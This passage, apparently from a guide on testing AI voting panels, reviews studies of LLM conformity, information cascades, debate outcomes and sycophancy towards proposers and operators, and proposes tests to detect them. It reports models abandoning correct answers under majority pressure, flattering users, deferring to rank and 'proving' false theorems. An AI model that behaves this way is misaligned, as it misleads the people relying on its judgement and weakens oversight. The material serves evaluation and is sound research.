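The rise in conformity with a model's own group is small, and for models of the same family it was not statistically significant. The fall in conformity with outsiders is better supported. However, models may also discount outsiders who are right, which weakens the case for mixed panels whose members know which model cast each vote. When six members of a model's own group gave the wrong answer and one outsider gave the right one, conformity rose to 21.4%. When a lone human contradicted six AI participants, the models sided with the AI majority at a similar rate, 20% of the time.

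Asking the models to reason before answering halved their conformity to unlabelled participants, bringing it down to 6.7%, and removed most of the differences between groups. An evaluator can check a panel for such effects by keeping the displayed votes the same and swapping the names attached to them.

### Close calls and clear ones

Following others matters less if models do it only when two options are about equally good. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this in October 2026 on six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence, to see which words it used and how often. They then offered it the word it had used most, an alternative and two fillers. The model chose 100 times alone and 100 times with each number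 of invented participants, who all chose whichever of the two non-filler words the model had picked less often alone.

When the alternative was a word the model itself sometimes used, ten participants raised that word's share of the choices by 49 percentage points on average. The rise was 30 points for words the model had never used but that were close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for words with a very different meaning.

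This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that current models don't accept just any answer a group gives. But the near alternatives were also suitable words, so choosing them did no harm. A bad proposal may also look close to a good one. The small models on the safety panels were far less selective. After six people answered "unsafe", they gave the same answer for 85.7% of the harmless items that they had rated 0 out of 10 for severity when alone.

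Rajasekaran and Vasileiou link the model's own words to informational influence and the words it never used to normative influence. The link is weak, since a model could accept a new word because it was better than its own. Bito and colleagues' comparison of secret and named ballots separates the two kinds of influence more cleanly. There is also no control that presents the text without a speaker, so repeated text may explain some of the shifts in these models too.

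The results suggest that proposals seeded to test a panel should range from obviously bad to borderline. If members follow others only on the borderline ones, visible votes may make the panel look more united than it is without leading it to approve the worst proposals.

### How many votes it takes

In the frontier models, a single participant raised an alternative's share by 22 points if the model already sometimes used that alternative. The average effect grew with the number of participants up to five, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. A test with five invented votes may therefore show most of the effect.

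In the safety-panel study, Qwen2.5-7B switched on 6% of items when nobody had wrongly called the item unsafe, 35% when three people had, and 91% when six had. Mistral-7B switched on every item even when nobody had called the item unsafe. That is hard to reconcile with a separate test in the same study, in which Mistral-7B wrongly flagged only about a fifth to a third of harmless items after six abstentions. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are easier to trust because its switching rate started so low.

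An evaluator can learn more from divided votes than from unanimous ones. In Asch's experiments, a single ally removed most of the majority's influence on people. But in Soffer and colleagues' tests with unlabelled participants, one ally did not help on average, and models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time without an ally and 14.1% with one. The smallest models did so 27.8% of the time with no ally, 25.2% with two allies out of seven, and 3.5% with four, so they seem to have chosen whichever answer had more votes. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 7.1% of the time with no ally, and less often with each ally added.

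A single dissenting vote may do little to protect a panel of small models from a mistaken majority. The evaluator can test this by showing the models the same bad proposal with approvals leading seven to zero, six to one, five to two and so on.

### Large groups and the majority force

In some groups, members can change their votes repeatedly as they watch the others. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied the simplest version of this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), which ScienceAlert reports has since appeared in *Science Advances*. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary options. Then one randomly chosen agent at a time saw a list of everyone else's choices and chose again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

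For nearly every model, the chance of choosing the first option fitted one curve:

P = ½ × (tanh(β × m) + 1)

Here *m* is the first option's lead as a share of the group, so a 70–30 split gives 0.4, and β is the majority force. If 70% of the group favours an option, an agent chooses it about 60% of the time when β is 0.5, 69% when β is 1 and 92% when β is 3. A small lead tends to fade when β is below 1, because agents reproduce it too weakly, and grows when β is above 1. The whole group agrees quickly only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 1.2 for ten agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

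The majority force usually weakened as groups grew, so agreement became very unlikely beyond a certain size. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000. These models are now old, and the figures shouldn't be applied to their successors. But most panels have five or ten members, well below the lowest of these limits. If newer models behave similarly, copying alone could make a typical panel unanimous on a question where neither option is better.

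Researchers disagree about why the force weakens. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to how models estimate the number of opinions on each side from a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference in simple counting tasks as lists grew longer, and concluded that the social setting was involved. If the first explanation is right, voters might copy each other more when shown a total, such as "34 for, 16 against", than when shown 50 separate votes. An evaluator should therefore show votes in the format that the panel uses.

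Real proposals differ in quality, and the formula can allow for this with one more term:

P = ½ × (tanh(β × m + h) + 1)

*h* is positive if the member leans towards approval when the others are evenly split, and negative if it leans towards rejection. Suppose a member approves a bad proposal 20% of the time when the others are evenly split, which makes *h* about −0.69. If everyone else approves, the member approves 40% of the time with a β of 0.5 but 83% of the time with a β of 1.5. An evaluator can show the member many different splits on proposals of known quality, then estimate *h* and β by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes.

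With a β of 3, a large group whose members keep revising their votes would end up approving this bad proposal almost unanimously if more than about two-thirds started in favour, and rejecting it otherwise. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that newer work has similarly found groups of individually aligned agents reaching stable, misaligned states through conformity alone.

### Voting in sequence

Members can also end up copying earlier votes when each votes once, in turn, and reasons sensibly. Economists call this an information cascade. Suppose half of proposals are good, and each member's own assessment is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Each member sees the earlier votes and votes for the more probable answer, trusting its own assessment if the evidence is balanced.

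If the first two members approve, the third should approve even if its own assessment is unfavourable, because two favourable assessments and one unfavourable one make the proposal 80% likely to be good. The third's vote gives the fourth member no information, since the third would have approved either way. The fourth and all later members are therefore in the same position as the third, and they approve too.

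| Result with nine members | Private ballots | Votes in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| A bad proposal wins every vote | About 1 in 2 million | 4% |
| A good proposal wins every vote | 13% | 64% |
| The majority is right | 98% | 94% |

When members vote in sequence and all approve, the proposal is 94% likely to be good, the same as after the first two approvals. The last seven votes add no information. Each member reasoned correctly and did the best it could for its own accuracy, but the panel lost the benefit of seven independent assessments.

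Cascades of approval start even more easily when members expect good proposals. If they know that 75% of proposals are good, one approval is enough to start a cascade, and a fifth of bad proposals will win every member's vote. If they know that 90% are good, each member's best choice is to approve, whatever its own assessment. That panel would approve everything even on private ballots, where members can't copy each other. To detect this, the evaluator can ask members what they found wrong with a proposal as well as how they vote.

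Following the majority is rational only if the other voters have information that the member lacks. In this example, two approvals outweigh a member's own doubts because they come from independent assessments of equal quality. If the earlier voters tend to make the same mistakes as the member, their approvals deserve much less weight. Kohli's nine judges provided about as much information as two independent voters, so seeing the other eight agree would have given a judge little more than one extra opinion.

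A record of past votes can't easily reveal a cascade, because later members will also agree with earlier ones when a proposal is plainly good. A better test is to replay the same proposals with the members voting in different random orders. If the result depends on who votes first, the early votes have too much influence. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* reports an experiment that suggests this kind of effect, in which the first answer to get a vote was more likely to win when votes were visible. A more direct test is to plant two approvals at the start of one replay and two rejections at the start of another.

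Planting a late rejection can show whether members understand how much evidence the earlier votes provide. Suppose six members approve in turn and the seventh rejects. A careful eighth member would realise that only the first two approvals reflected independent assessments. If it also had doubts, those doubts and the seventh member's rejection would balance the two approvals, and it would vote on its own assessment. A member that just counts votes would see six against one and approve.

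## Testing whether discussion changed minds by argument or by pressure

Agreement can rise during a discussion because the arguments are good or because members give way to a majority. To tell which happened, an evaluator needs to know which votes changed, in which direction, and in response to what.

### What to record in each round

The evaluator should collect a private ballot with reasons from each member before the discussion starts. In each later round, the evaluator should log every member's vote, the reasons for it and the exact text the member had just read. On seeded proposals, the evaluator can sort the changed votes into three kinds: wrong to right, right to wrong, and wrong to another wrong answer.

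Suppose ten members can approve a proposal, send it back for repairs or reject it. At first, six vote to send it back, three to approve it and one to reject it. After a discussion, nine vote to approve it and one still votes to send it back. Agreement, the share of members who chose the most common option, rises from 60% to 90%.

| First vote | Vote after discussion | Members | If the proposal needs repairs | If the proposal is sound |
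|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send back | Send back | 1 | Stays right | Stays wrong |
| Send back | Approve | 5 | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| Approve | Approve | 3 | Stays wrong | Stays right |
| Reject | Approve | 1 | Wrong to another wrong | Wrong to right |
| Members who are right | | | 60%, then 10% | 30%, then 90% |

An evaluator can tell whether discussion improved a decision only by using a proposal whose quality is already known. When models switch to approving a proposal after discussion, the switch is a mistake if the proposal needs repairs and a correction if it is sound, but the votes are the same either way.

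The log should also record whether another member had already given the new answer. A member that drops a right answer for one nobody else proposed has made a mistake, but it hasn't followed anyone.

Unreadable votes should be counted separately. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna at first limited each answer to 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On one test, Ministral-3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote such long replies to its peers that 82% of its answers were cut off before reaching a verdict. Debate seemed to lower its accuracy by 26 percentage points compared with revising alone. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3 points.

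### Counting gains and losses

The harmful and beneficial revision rates can't be compared directly, because the harmful rate applies to the members who start out right and the beneficial rate to those who start out wrong. If *p* is the share who start out right, *h* the harmful rate and *b* the beneficial rate, a discussion raises accuracy only when:

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *h*

If 80% of members start out right, a beneficial rate of 30% (wrong votes corrected) adds 6 points to the panel's accuracy, while a harmful rate of 10% (right votes abandoned) takes away 8. Members of a more accurate panel need to be more careful about changing their votes, because more of those votes are already right.

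When Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen2.5-7B agents debated hard multiple-choice questions, they corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and abandoned 12.9% of their right ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna call these exchanges constructive and infer that the vote itself must have spoiled the group's result. They seem to overlook that the agents had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. About 60% of the answers were right, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. On the same questions, Ministral corrected 17.7% of its wrong answers and abandoned 14.8% of its right ones. About 59% of its answers were right, so it lost more right answers than it gained.

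### Comparing debate with revising alone

As with visible votes, the evaluator needs a control group that answers again without reading anything from the others, for as many rounds as the discussion lasts. *The Cost of Consensus* included a control group like this in an experiment where teams of ten copies of one model answered a question, revised their answers twice, and took the most common answer as the result. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of mathematical word problems with large, unusual numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of multiple-choice questions on college physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers, with a warning that they might be wrong. In a third condition, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone changed the result.

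| Test and model | Accuracy: debate | Accuracy: unrelated reasoning | Accuracy: revising alone | Agreement: debate | Agreement: revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
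| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |

Debate did worse than revising alone in every row, although the differences for Llama were too small to rule out chance. It also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens.

In the first row, a single Qwen agent answered 25.6% of the GSM-Hard problems correctly, a team that debated answered 58.8%, and a team that did not communicate answered 61.0%. Without that last team as a control, the improvement over a single agent would seem to come from debate.

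Qwen's six-point loss on MMLU-Hard disappeared when Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the test with more randomness in the answers. Debate then scored 61.7% and revising alone 60.0%. Each figure comes from three runs of only 100 questions. The experiment is good evidence that debate among copies of a small model adds little, but weaker evidence that it usually does harm.

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard is the clear exception. In 100 cases, the team got the answer right after revising alone and wrong after debating. In 56 of these, a majority of the debating agents had been right before they read anything from their peers. Agreement was lower after debate than after revising alone, so the agents did not converge on a shared mistake. They abandoned 70% of their right answers, apparently because the extra text confused them. An evaluator who saw only the fall in accuracy might have blamed group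 pressure.

### What a conformity figure counts

*The Cost of Consensus* reports that agents adopted the most common answer among their peers in up to 85.5% of cases. The paper defines this as an agent abandoning its own reasoning to adopt that answer, but notes to two later tables describe the measure as the share of all agents whose answer matches the most common one, whether or not they changed their answer.

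The 85.5% figure, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, looks like the second kind of count. Before the agents had read anything from each other, 87.2% of them already gave the most common answer, so the measure would have been about as high if no agent had changed its answer. When agents read reasoning about unrelated questions, 25.4% of their answers still counted as "adopting" the most common one, which is about what chance would produce with four options.

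The 90.1% agreement after debate is 8 points higher than after revising alone, but only 3 points higher than at the start, because revising alone made the agents' answers more varied. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agreement rose from 58.4% to 83.5% with debate and to 73.0% without any contact between agents, so more than half of the rise happened without debate.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, matched the most common answer 95.4% of the time on GSM-Hard, and Bertalanič and Fortuna take this as a sign that larger models are more sycophantic. But they also recorded a harmful revision rate of zero for it in debate, compared with 1.7% when it revised alone, so its agents agreed almost completely without giving up right answers. Revising alone was still more accurate, at 63.0% compared with 58.6% for debate.

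A better measure of conformity is the share of members initially in the minority who switch to the majority's answer after the discussion, minus the share who make the same switch when revising alone.

### Right answers that lose the vote

Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured the oracle gap, the difference between how often at least one agent had the right answer and how often the group chose it. The gap reached 32.3 points for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where at least one agent was right on 53.0% of the problems but the group chose the right answer on only 20.7%.

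They treat a large gap as a sign that agents discarded right answers under social influence. On MMLU-Hard, though, the gap was larger for all three models when agents revised their answers alone than when they debated. For Llama, it was 41.7 points after revising alone and 24.3 points after debate. When ten agents spread their answers across four options, at least one will often be right by luck, and the gap mostly reflects that spread. Discussion can therefore shrink the gap by eliminating either wrong answers or right ones.

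An evaluator can learn more by tracking each right answer from the private ballot onward, recording how many members held it, who argued for it, and in which round they dropped it. A right answer that fell from six supporters to one tells the evaluator much more about the discussion than a right answer that only a single member happened to guess.

### Agreeable and contrary debaters

Yao and colleagues looked more directly for sycophancy, which they define as agreement that puts harmony ahead of an agent's role in the debate. Two or three agents running on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B debated for five rounds, sometimes with a judge choosing between their answers.

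Their first measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers debates that began in disagreement with at least one agent right. It is the share of these that did not end with every agent right. For two Qwen agents, it was 63% on MMLU Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and 82% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. With two agents, exactly one starts out right in these debates, so choosing between their answers by coin toss would fail about half the time. The debates on CommonsenseQA did much worse than that. However, the measure is strict, because it also counts a debate as a failure when the agent with the right answer keeps it but the other agent doesn't adopt it.

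Their second measure records how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement. For the third, another model, GPT-5-mini, read the dialogue and scored each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). These two measures correlated at 0.90 on CommonsenseQA, which Yao and colleagues read as evidence that agents lose right answers by agreeing superficially.

The two measures overlap, though. GPT-5-mini was prompted to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, and an agent that abandons a right answer in a debate has usually done that. The score also depends on how the agent explains itself, so an agent that follows the majority but writes a fluent justification may get a low score.

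Yao and colleagues then used prompts to give each debater one of eight personas, from a "troublemaker" who puts independent reasoning first to a "peacemaker" who puts harmony first, and tested every pairing. On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9%, and did worst when both were peacemakers. Pairs of one Qwen and one Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%. Personas mattered more on MMLU Pro, where the mixed pair's best and worst combinations were 5.9 points apart. The judge's persona made little difference.

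Yao and colleagues recommend mixing agreeable debaters ("peacemakers") with contrary ones ("troublemakers"). The evidence is thin, since the mixed-model pair did best on CommonsenseQA when both agents were troublemakers. They also chose the best of dozens of combinations after seeing the results, so part of that combination's advantage is probably luck. A single Qwen agent scored 85.5% on CommonsenseQA, higher than any of these pairs. Avoiding a panel of only peacemakers seems sensible, but an operator can't expect a contrary persona to make a poor discussion useful.

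### When a lone member is right

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. The study ran ten different groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B, on three tests.

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. All ten groups lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, some by less than a point. The largest fall on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was from 40.0% to 28.0%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistrals. Six of the ten groups improved on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Wynn and colleagues had no control in which agents revised their answers alone, so they can't tell how much of each change came from the discussion. Their prompt also presented the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and asked for "an updated answer", which may have encouraged agents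 to change their answers.

Agents were more likely to abandon a right answer when fewer of the others in the group shared it, and most likely when none did. Wynn and colleagues see this as evidence of social influence, but the pattern doesn't separate pressure from a sensible use of evidence, because being outnumbered two to one is a reason to doubt one's answer.

They also tried to counter sycophancy with a new prompt telling each agent that it would receive a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases there were more of them.

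The reward existed only as a sentence in the prompt, so we can infer little from the result about what training with real rewards would do. The result also has two possible explanations. Agents may have kept trying to please each other despite the instruction, or they may have been trying to answer correctly all along and changed their answers because they believed the others. In the second case, a reward for being right gives them no reason to act differently, and they need a better way to judge their peers' arguments.

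### Swapping the argument

Members' explanations often don't reveal why they changed their votes, so a better test is to change the argument and see whether they still switch.

Suppose several members have privately approved a proposal. A colleague then votes against it, and the evaluator varies the colleague's reason while keeping its length and tone similar. Fresh copies of each member read each version. The most useful comparison is between a proposal with no spending limit and the same proposal with one added. The colleague objects to both that there is no limit, which is true only of the first.

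The table gives invented results for three members, as the share of approvals that become rejections.

| What the member reads | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to vote again | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| A vote against, with no reason | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| A vote against, with a reason copied from another proposal | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| "There is no spending limit", when there is one | 10% | 60% | 70% |
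| "There is no spending limit", when there is none | 80% | 65% | 75% |

Member A checks the objection against the proposal and changes its vote only when the objection is true. Member B follows the vote almost regardless of the reason. Member C responds to reasons but doesn't check them, so anyone with a plausible argument can change its vote in either direction. A and C would look much alike in logs of ordinary discussions, since both change their votes after relevant arguments and ignore votes given without reasons.

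The evaluator should also run the test in the other direction, with members who privately rejected a flawed proposal and a colleague who approves it. A panel that approves nearly everything may contain members who check objections carefully but accept any reassurance.

Published evidence on this test is limited. *The Cost of Consensus* includes the closest example, a condition in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen was more accurate on both tests with this unrelated reasoning than with relevant reasoning, so reading its peers' arguments gave it no measurable advantage. But the swap replaced the peers' answers along with their arguments, so it can't show which of the two had influenced the agents. The unrelated reasoning may also have helped by demonstrating useful arithmetic. The agents saw only about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which may have cut good arguments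 short.

### Whether the arguments are different

Discussion adds little if all the members reason in the same way. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) reports a test of how similarly three copies of Qwen2.5-14B reasoned when given different role prompts. Software converted each copy's written reasoning on each of 100 school mathematics problems into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between the copies' lists was 0.888, where 1 is the maximum.

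That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because three correct solutions to the same problem ought to be similar. The choice of conversion software also strongly affected the results. An evaluator could instead compare how similar members' reasons are before and after discussion. If members' votes converge while their reasons stay as different as before, they may be going along with the majority. If they all start repeating one member's argument, the evaluator should check whether that argument is correct.

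### Points that only one member raises

Discussion helps mainly because one member can tell the others something they don't know. Research on human groups gives some reason to doubt that this happens reliably. In the 1980s, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups tend to discuss information several members already have and neglect what only one member knows.

In *LLM councils show groupthink*, Krishnan (2026) looked for a similar effect in panels of models. He gave several models sixteen open-ended tasks, half on strategy and half on writing. In one setup, another model blended their answers into a final one. In a second, the models reviewed each other's answers before a chair wrote the summary. In a third, a model picked the best answer. Krishnan used a model to break the answers into separate ideas, and two judges rated the ideas without knowing which models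 had produced them or which had been kept in the final answer.

Blending kept about 22% of the good ideas that only one model had produced, and peer review kept 24%. Picking one whole answer kept 37%, more than either kind of collaboration. Peer review kept about a third of the good ideas that several models shared.

The experiment is small, and Krishnan notes that there were few shared ideas to count. Leaving out a good idea isn't always a mistake, because a final answer has limited space. These panels also wrote answers instead of voting. Still, the result suggests a risk for panels that vote on a summary of their discussion, because a fatal objection that only one member noticed may never reach the summary.

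The same method works for objections. The evaluator lists every objection from the private ballots, then marks whether the panel answered it, accepted it or dropped it without a reply. If a member raises a serious objection in private, never mentions it in the discussion and then votes to approve, the others can't have persuaded that member that the objection was wrong.

In another test, the evaluator gives an important fact to only one member. Suppose 90% of members approve a software change when voting alone, but only 10% do if each has privately read a log showing that the change failed last month. The evaluator gives the log to one member and lets the panel talk. If approval falls to 30%, discussion has moved the panel three-quarters of the way from the uninformed result to the fully informed one. If approval stays at 90%, the evaluator can check whether the member failed to mention the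 log or the others ignored it.

### When discussion helps

Wynn and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which debate improved reasoning and truthfulness, and their own results include some gains. After discussion, a group with one agent from each of their three models improved from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU and from 86.8% to 90.2% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. But GPT-4o mini, the group's strongest member, scored 82.6% and 93.2% on its own. Discussion closed less than a quarter of the gap to its score on MMLU and more than half on GSM8K.

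One explanation is that members can check a mathematical solution once someone has written it out, but often have to decide whom to believe about a claim about the world. If so, discussion would be more useful for code changes and budgets than for matters of judgement. But the experiments in *The Cost of Consensus* don't fully fit this explanation, since Ministral's worst losses were in mathematics.

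*The Cost of Consensus* also reports the largest gain over revising alone. A team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0% after revising alone. Debate may have helped because each model supplied information the other lacked, but this was a single run of 100 problems. The same team lost 6.5 points on MMLU-Hard, and a mix of Qwen and Llama agents gained nothing on either test.

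Members that don't change their answers lightly may also benefit more from discussion. Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 86% on MMLU-Hard with a simple vote, 87% after revising alone and 90% after debate. In the first round of debate, 3.3% of its answers changed from wrong to right and only 0.6% from right to wrong. This is consistent with agents weighing arguments, but a gain of three or four percentage points could be luck, and debate slightly lowered the model's score in mathematics.

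In Yao and colleagues' experiments, adding a third debater or a judge helped more than changing the debaters' personas. Two Qwen agents scored 66.6% on MMLU Pro without a judge and 71.1% with one, while three Qwen agents scored 72.1% without a judge. But the experiments did not include a simple vote among three agents, which might have produced some of the same gain without discussion. An evaluator should therefore compare a panel's result after discussion both with a vote on its private ballots and with the result when its members revise alone.

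## Testing for sycophancy towards the proposer or operator

A private ballot stops a member from copying the others, but the prompt may still include who wrote the proposal or which result the operator wants, and the proposal may open with a confident pitch. Comparing private votes with visible ones won't reveal deference to these cues, because they are present in both cases.

An evaluator can change one of these cues at a time while keeping the proposal the same. But a changed vote is hard to interpret, because the author's identity can be real evidence about the proposal.

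### Hiding the author

The evaluator shows one fresh copy of each panel member the proposal with its author's name, and shows another copy the same text attributed to "a proposer". The evaluator also has to remove titles, signatures and remarks such as "as I argued last week" from the anonymous version. If the evaluator plants a deliberately bad proposal, it has to carry a real proposer's name. This is safer with copies outside the live panel, because the live agents then can't remember the bad proposal and hold it against its supposed author.

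Suppose members approve 60% of bad proposals when a well-known name is attached and 20% when there is no name. Two-thirds of the wrong approvals of the named proposals then depend on the name.

Writing style can also reveal who wrote a proposal. To check, the evaluator can ask another copy of the voter to guess the author of each one. If the copy does much better than chance, an unrelated model can rewrite all the proposals in the same plain style. Someone should then check that the planted flaws are still there.

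An evaluator can also test whether a confident pitch sways votes by rewriting it plainly, with the same claims, and comparing the votes on the two versions. A vote that changes is hard to justify unless the author's confidence has been a good guide in the past.

Length needs the same treatment. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models rank eight answers to each of 620 medical questions. Each doubling of an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher. Longer answers may have been more complete, but the paper also cites an experiment in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when they had been written for unrelated questions.

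### When the author's name is good evidence

A member can be right to change its vote because of who wrote the proposal. Suppose it notices a weakness that is twice as common in bad proposals as in good ones. If half of all proposals are good, this one is only 33% likely to be good, and the member should reject it. But if 90% of this author's past proposals were good, this one is 82% likely to be good, and approving it is sensible.

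Now suppose the flaw is a hundred times as common in bad proposals as in good ones. Even with the same author, the proposal is only about 8% likely to be good. A sensible voter should therefore use an author's good reputation to decide doubtful cases, but not to excuse an obvious flaw. If the author's name changes votes on proposals with clear flaws, that is strong evidence of sycophancy.

The evaluator can also compare the effects of a proposer's record and rank. The evaluator tells one copy of the voter that 45 of the proposer's last 50 proposals were good, and tells another only that the proposer is the chief executive. If rank raises approval more than the record does, the voter is probably deferring to rank. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy in long conversations, similarly allows a model to consider how reliable a source is, but not to accept a claim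 just because the speaker is senior.

A reader can't check some claims from the proposal alone, such as "I ran the tests and they all passed", and it is reasonable to trust a reliable author on these. To measure deference, an evaluator should therefore choose flaws that a reader can find in the proposal.

### Swapping the author

Attributing the same text to different authors shows which ones the members favour, which hiding the author can't do. The evaluator presents the text as the work of an unknown person, a senior manager, a copy of the voter's own model and a rival company's model. The prompt can give all four the same track record so that reputation doesn't affect the comparison. Any remaining difference in how members vote on a clearly flawed proposal is hard to justify.

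Published results vary considerably. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Mistral, DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 2 agreed slightly less with statements attributed to an LLM than with unlabelled ones. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed slightly more when a statement had any named source, human or machine. All these shifts were below 1% and would rarely change a vote.

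Other experiments found clearer patterns. In one, cited by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, judges favoured work attributed to experts, followed by humans, LLMs and unknown authors. In another, by Saraf and colleagues, the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself, while Gemini marked down work under its own name. The reputation of the two names explains both results, but an evaluator who had tested only Claude might have concluded that it was loyal to its own model.

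### When the proposer asks in person

A proposer may also address the voter directly, much as a user asks a chatbot for advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts.

Part of the evidence came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In the preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, the models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 cases where the forum had blamed the writer. That figure alone doesn't prove deference, because every case had the same right answer by the forum's standard, and a model answering at random would have sided with about half the writers.

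A better test is to retell the same dispute from the other side. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts. Even this result could come from general leniency, since a model that never blames anyone would clear both sides. A third version, told by neither party, would help separate sycophancy from leniency.

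A test for a panel might use a proposal to move 100 credits from one agent to another. One copy of the voter hears from the agent who would gain, one from the agent who would lose, and one from neither. All three copies should get the same facts, because a voter given different facts may reasonably vote differently. If the voter still sides with whichever agent it heard from, that is sycophancy.

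### Changing what the operator wants

An operator can inadvertently reveal a preference in a prompt with a phrase such as "we hope to launch this on Friday". The evaluator compares the original prompt with one that leaves the preference out and one that reverses it.

The reversed version is essential for a panel that approves nearly everything, because its approval rate has almost no room to rise. Such a panel might approve 98% of good seeded proposals when the operator hopes to adopt them or states no preference, but only 60% when the operator hopes to keep the current system. The members would then clearly be responding to the operator's preference.

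The reversed prompt should change only the result the operator wants, not the standard for a good proposal. If the operator says security matters more than speed this month, members should judge proposals differently. A deadline can also be a fair reason to choose a simpler design, but it doesn't make a security hole safe.

Repeated requests may sway a model more than a single one. Pulipaka and colleagues tested models in conversations where a simulated user kept pushing for an unjustified answer, and 94% of the failures their judge cited came after the model's first reply. A panel that votes once may therefore be less exposed to this pressure, unless the operator keeps sending rejected proposals back. An evaluator can test this by returning a rejected proposal with "we would really like to approve this, please reconsider" and comparing the result with that of a neutral request to vote again.

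### Asking for criticism

The way an operator words a task can also suggest the expected answer. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked ten models to prove 504 false mathematical statements. GPT-5 mini produced the statements by altering problems from 2025 competitions to make them false but plausible, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked them. GPT-5 "proved" 29.0% of the false statements and DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.2%.

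Some of these failures were probably mistakes rather than attempts to please, since a model that can't solve a problem will find it harder to notice that someone has altered it. On problems that require a written proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it had solved the original version, and 47.7% when it hadn't.

The prompt's wording still mattered a great deal. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check the statement before trying to prove it, DeepSeek-V3.1's sycophancy rate fell by 34.1 percentage points, to about 36%, although its mathematical ability was the same.

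Much of the improvement came from models that proved the correct theorem without pointing out that the one they had been given was false. A panel member that did this would correct a proposal in its reasoning and then approve the uncorrected version. The evaluator should therefore ask members to list any changes their approval depends on.

One test gives copies of the same panel member a proposal with a planted flaw. The first copy simply votes, while the second names the proposal's most serious problem before voting. If the first approves the proposal but the second finds the flaw and rejects it, the member was able to detect the flaw. The first copy may still have missed it through careless reading rather than sycophancy. To check this, a third copy can list the proposal's main features before voting, which takes similar effort but doesn't invite criticism. If this copy also catches the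 flaw, the member probably just needed to read more carefully.

Asking for criticism can also make a model defer to the operator. A member that approves a proposal when asked to support it and rejects the same proposal when asked to criticise it is following the operator both times.

### When voters judge their own proposals

Models may also favour proposals they wrote themselves. This raises approval in the same way as sycophancy, and the same kind of test can detect it, although it isn't strictly sycophancy because it pleases nobody else.

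Ansari and colleagues had eight models each answer medical questions and then rank all eight answers without seeing who had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32.

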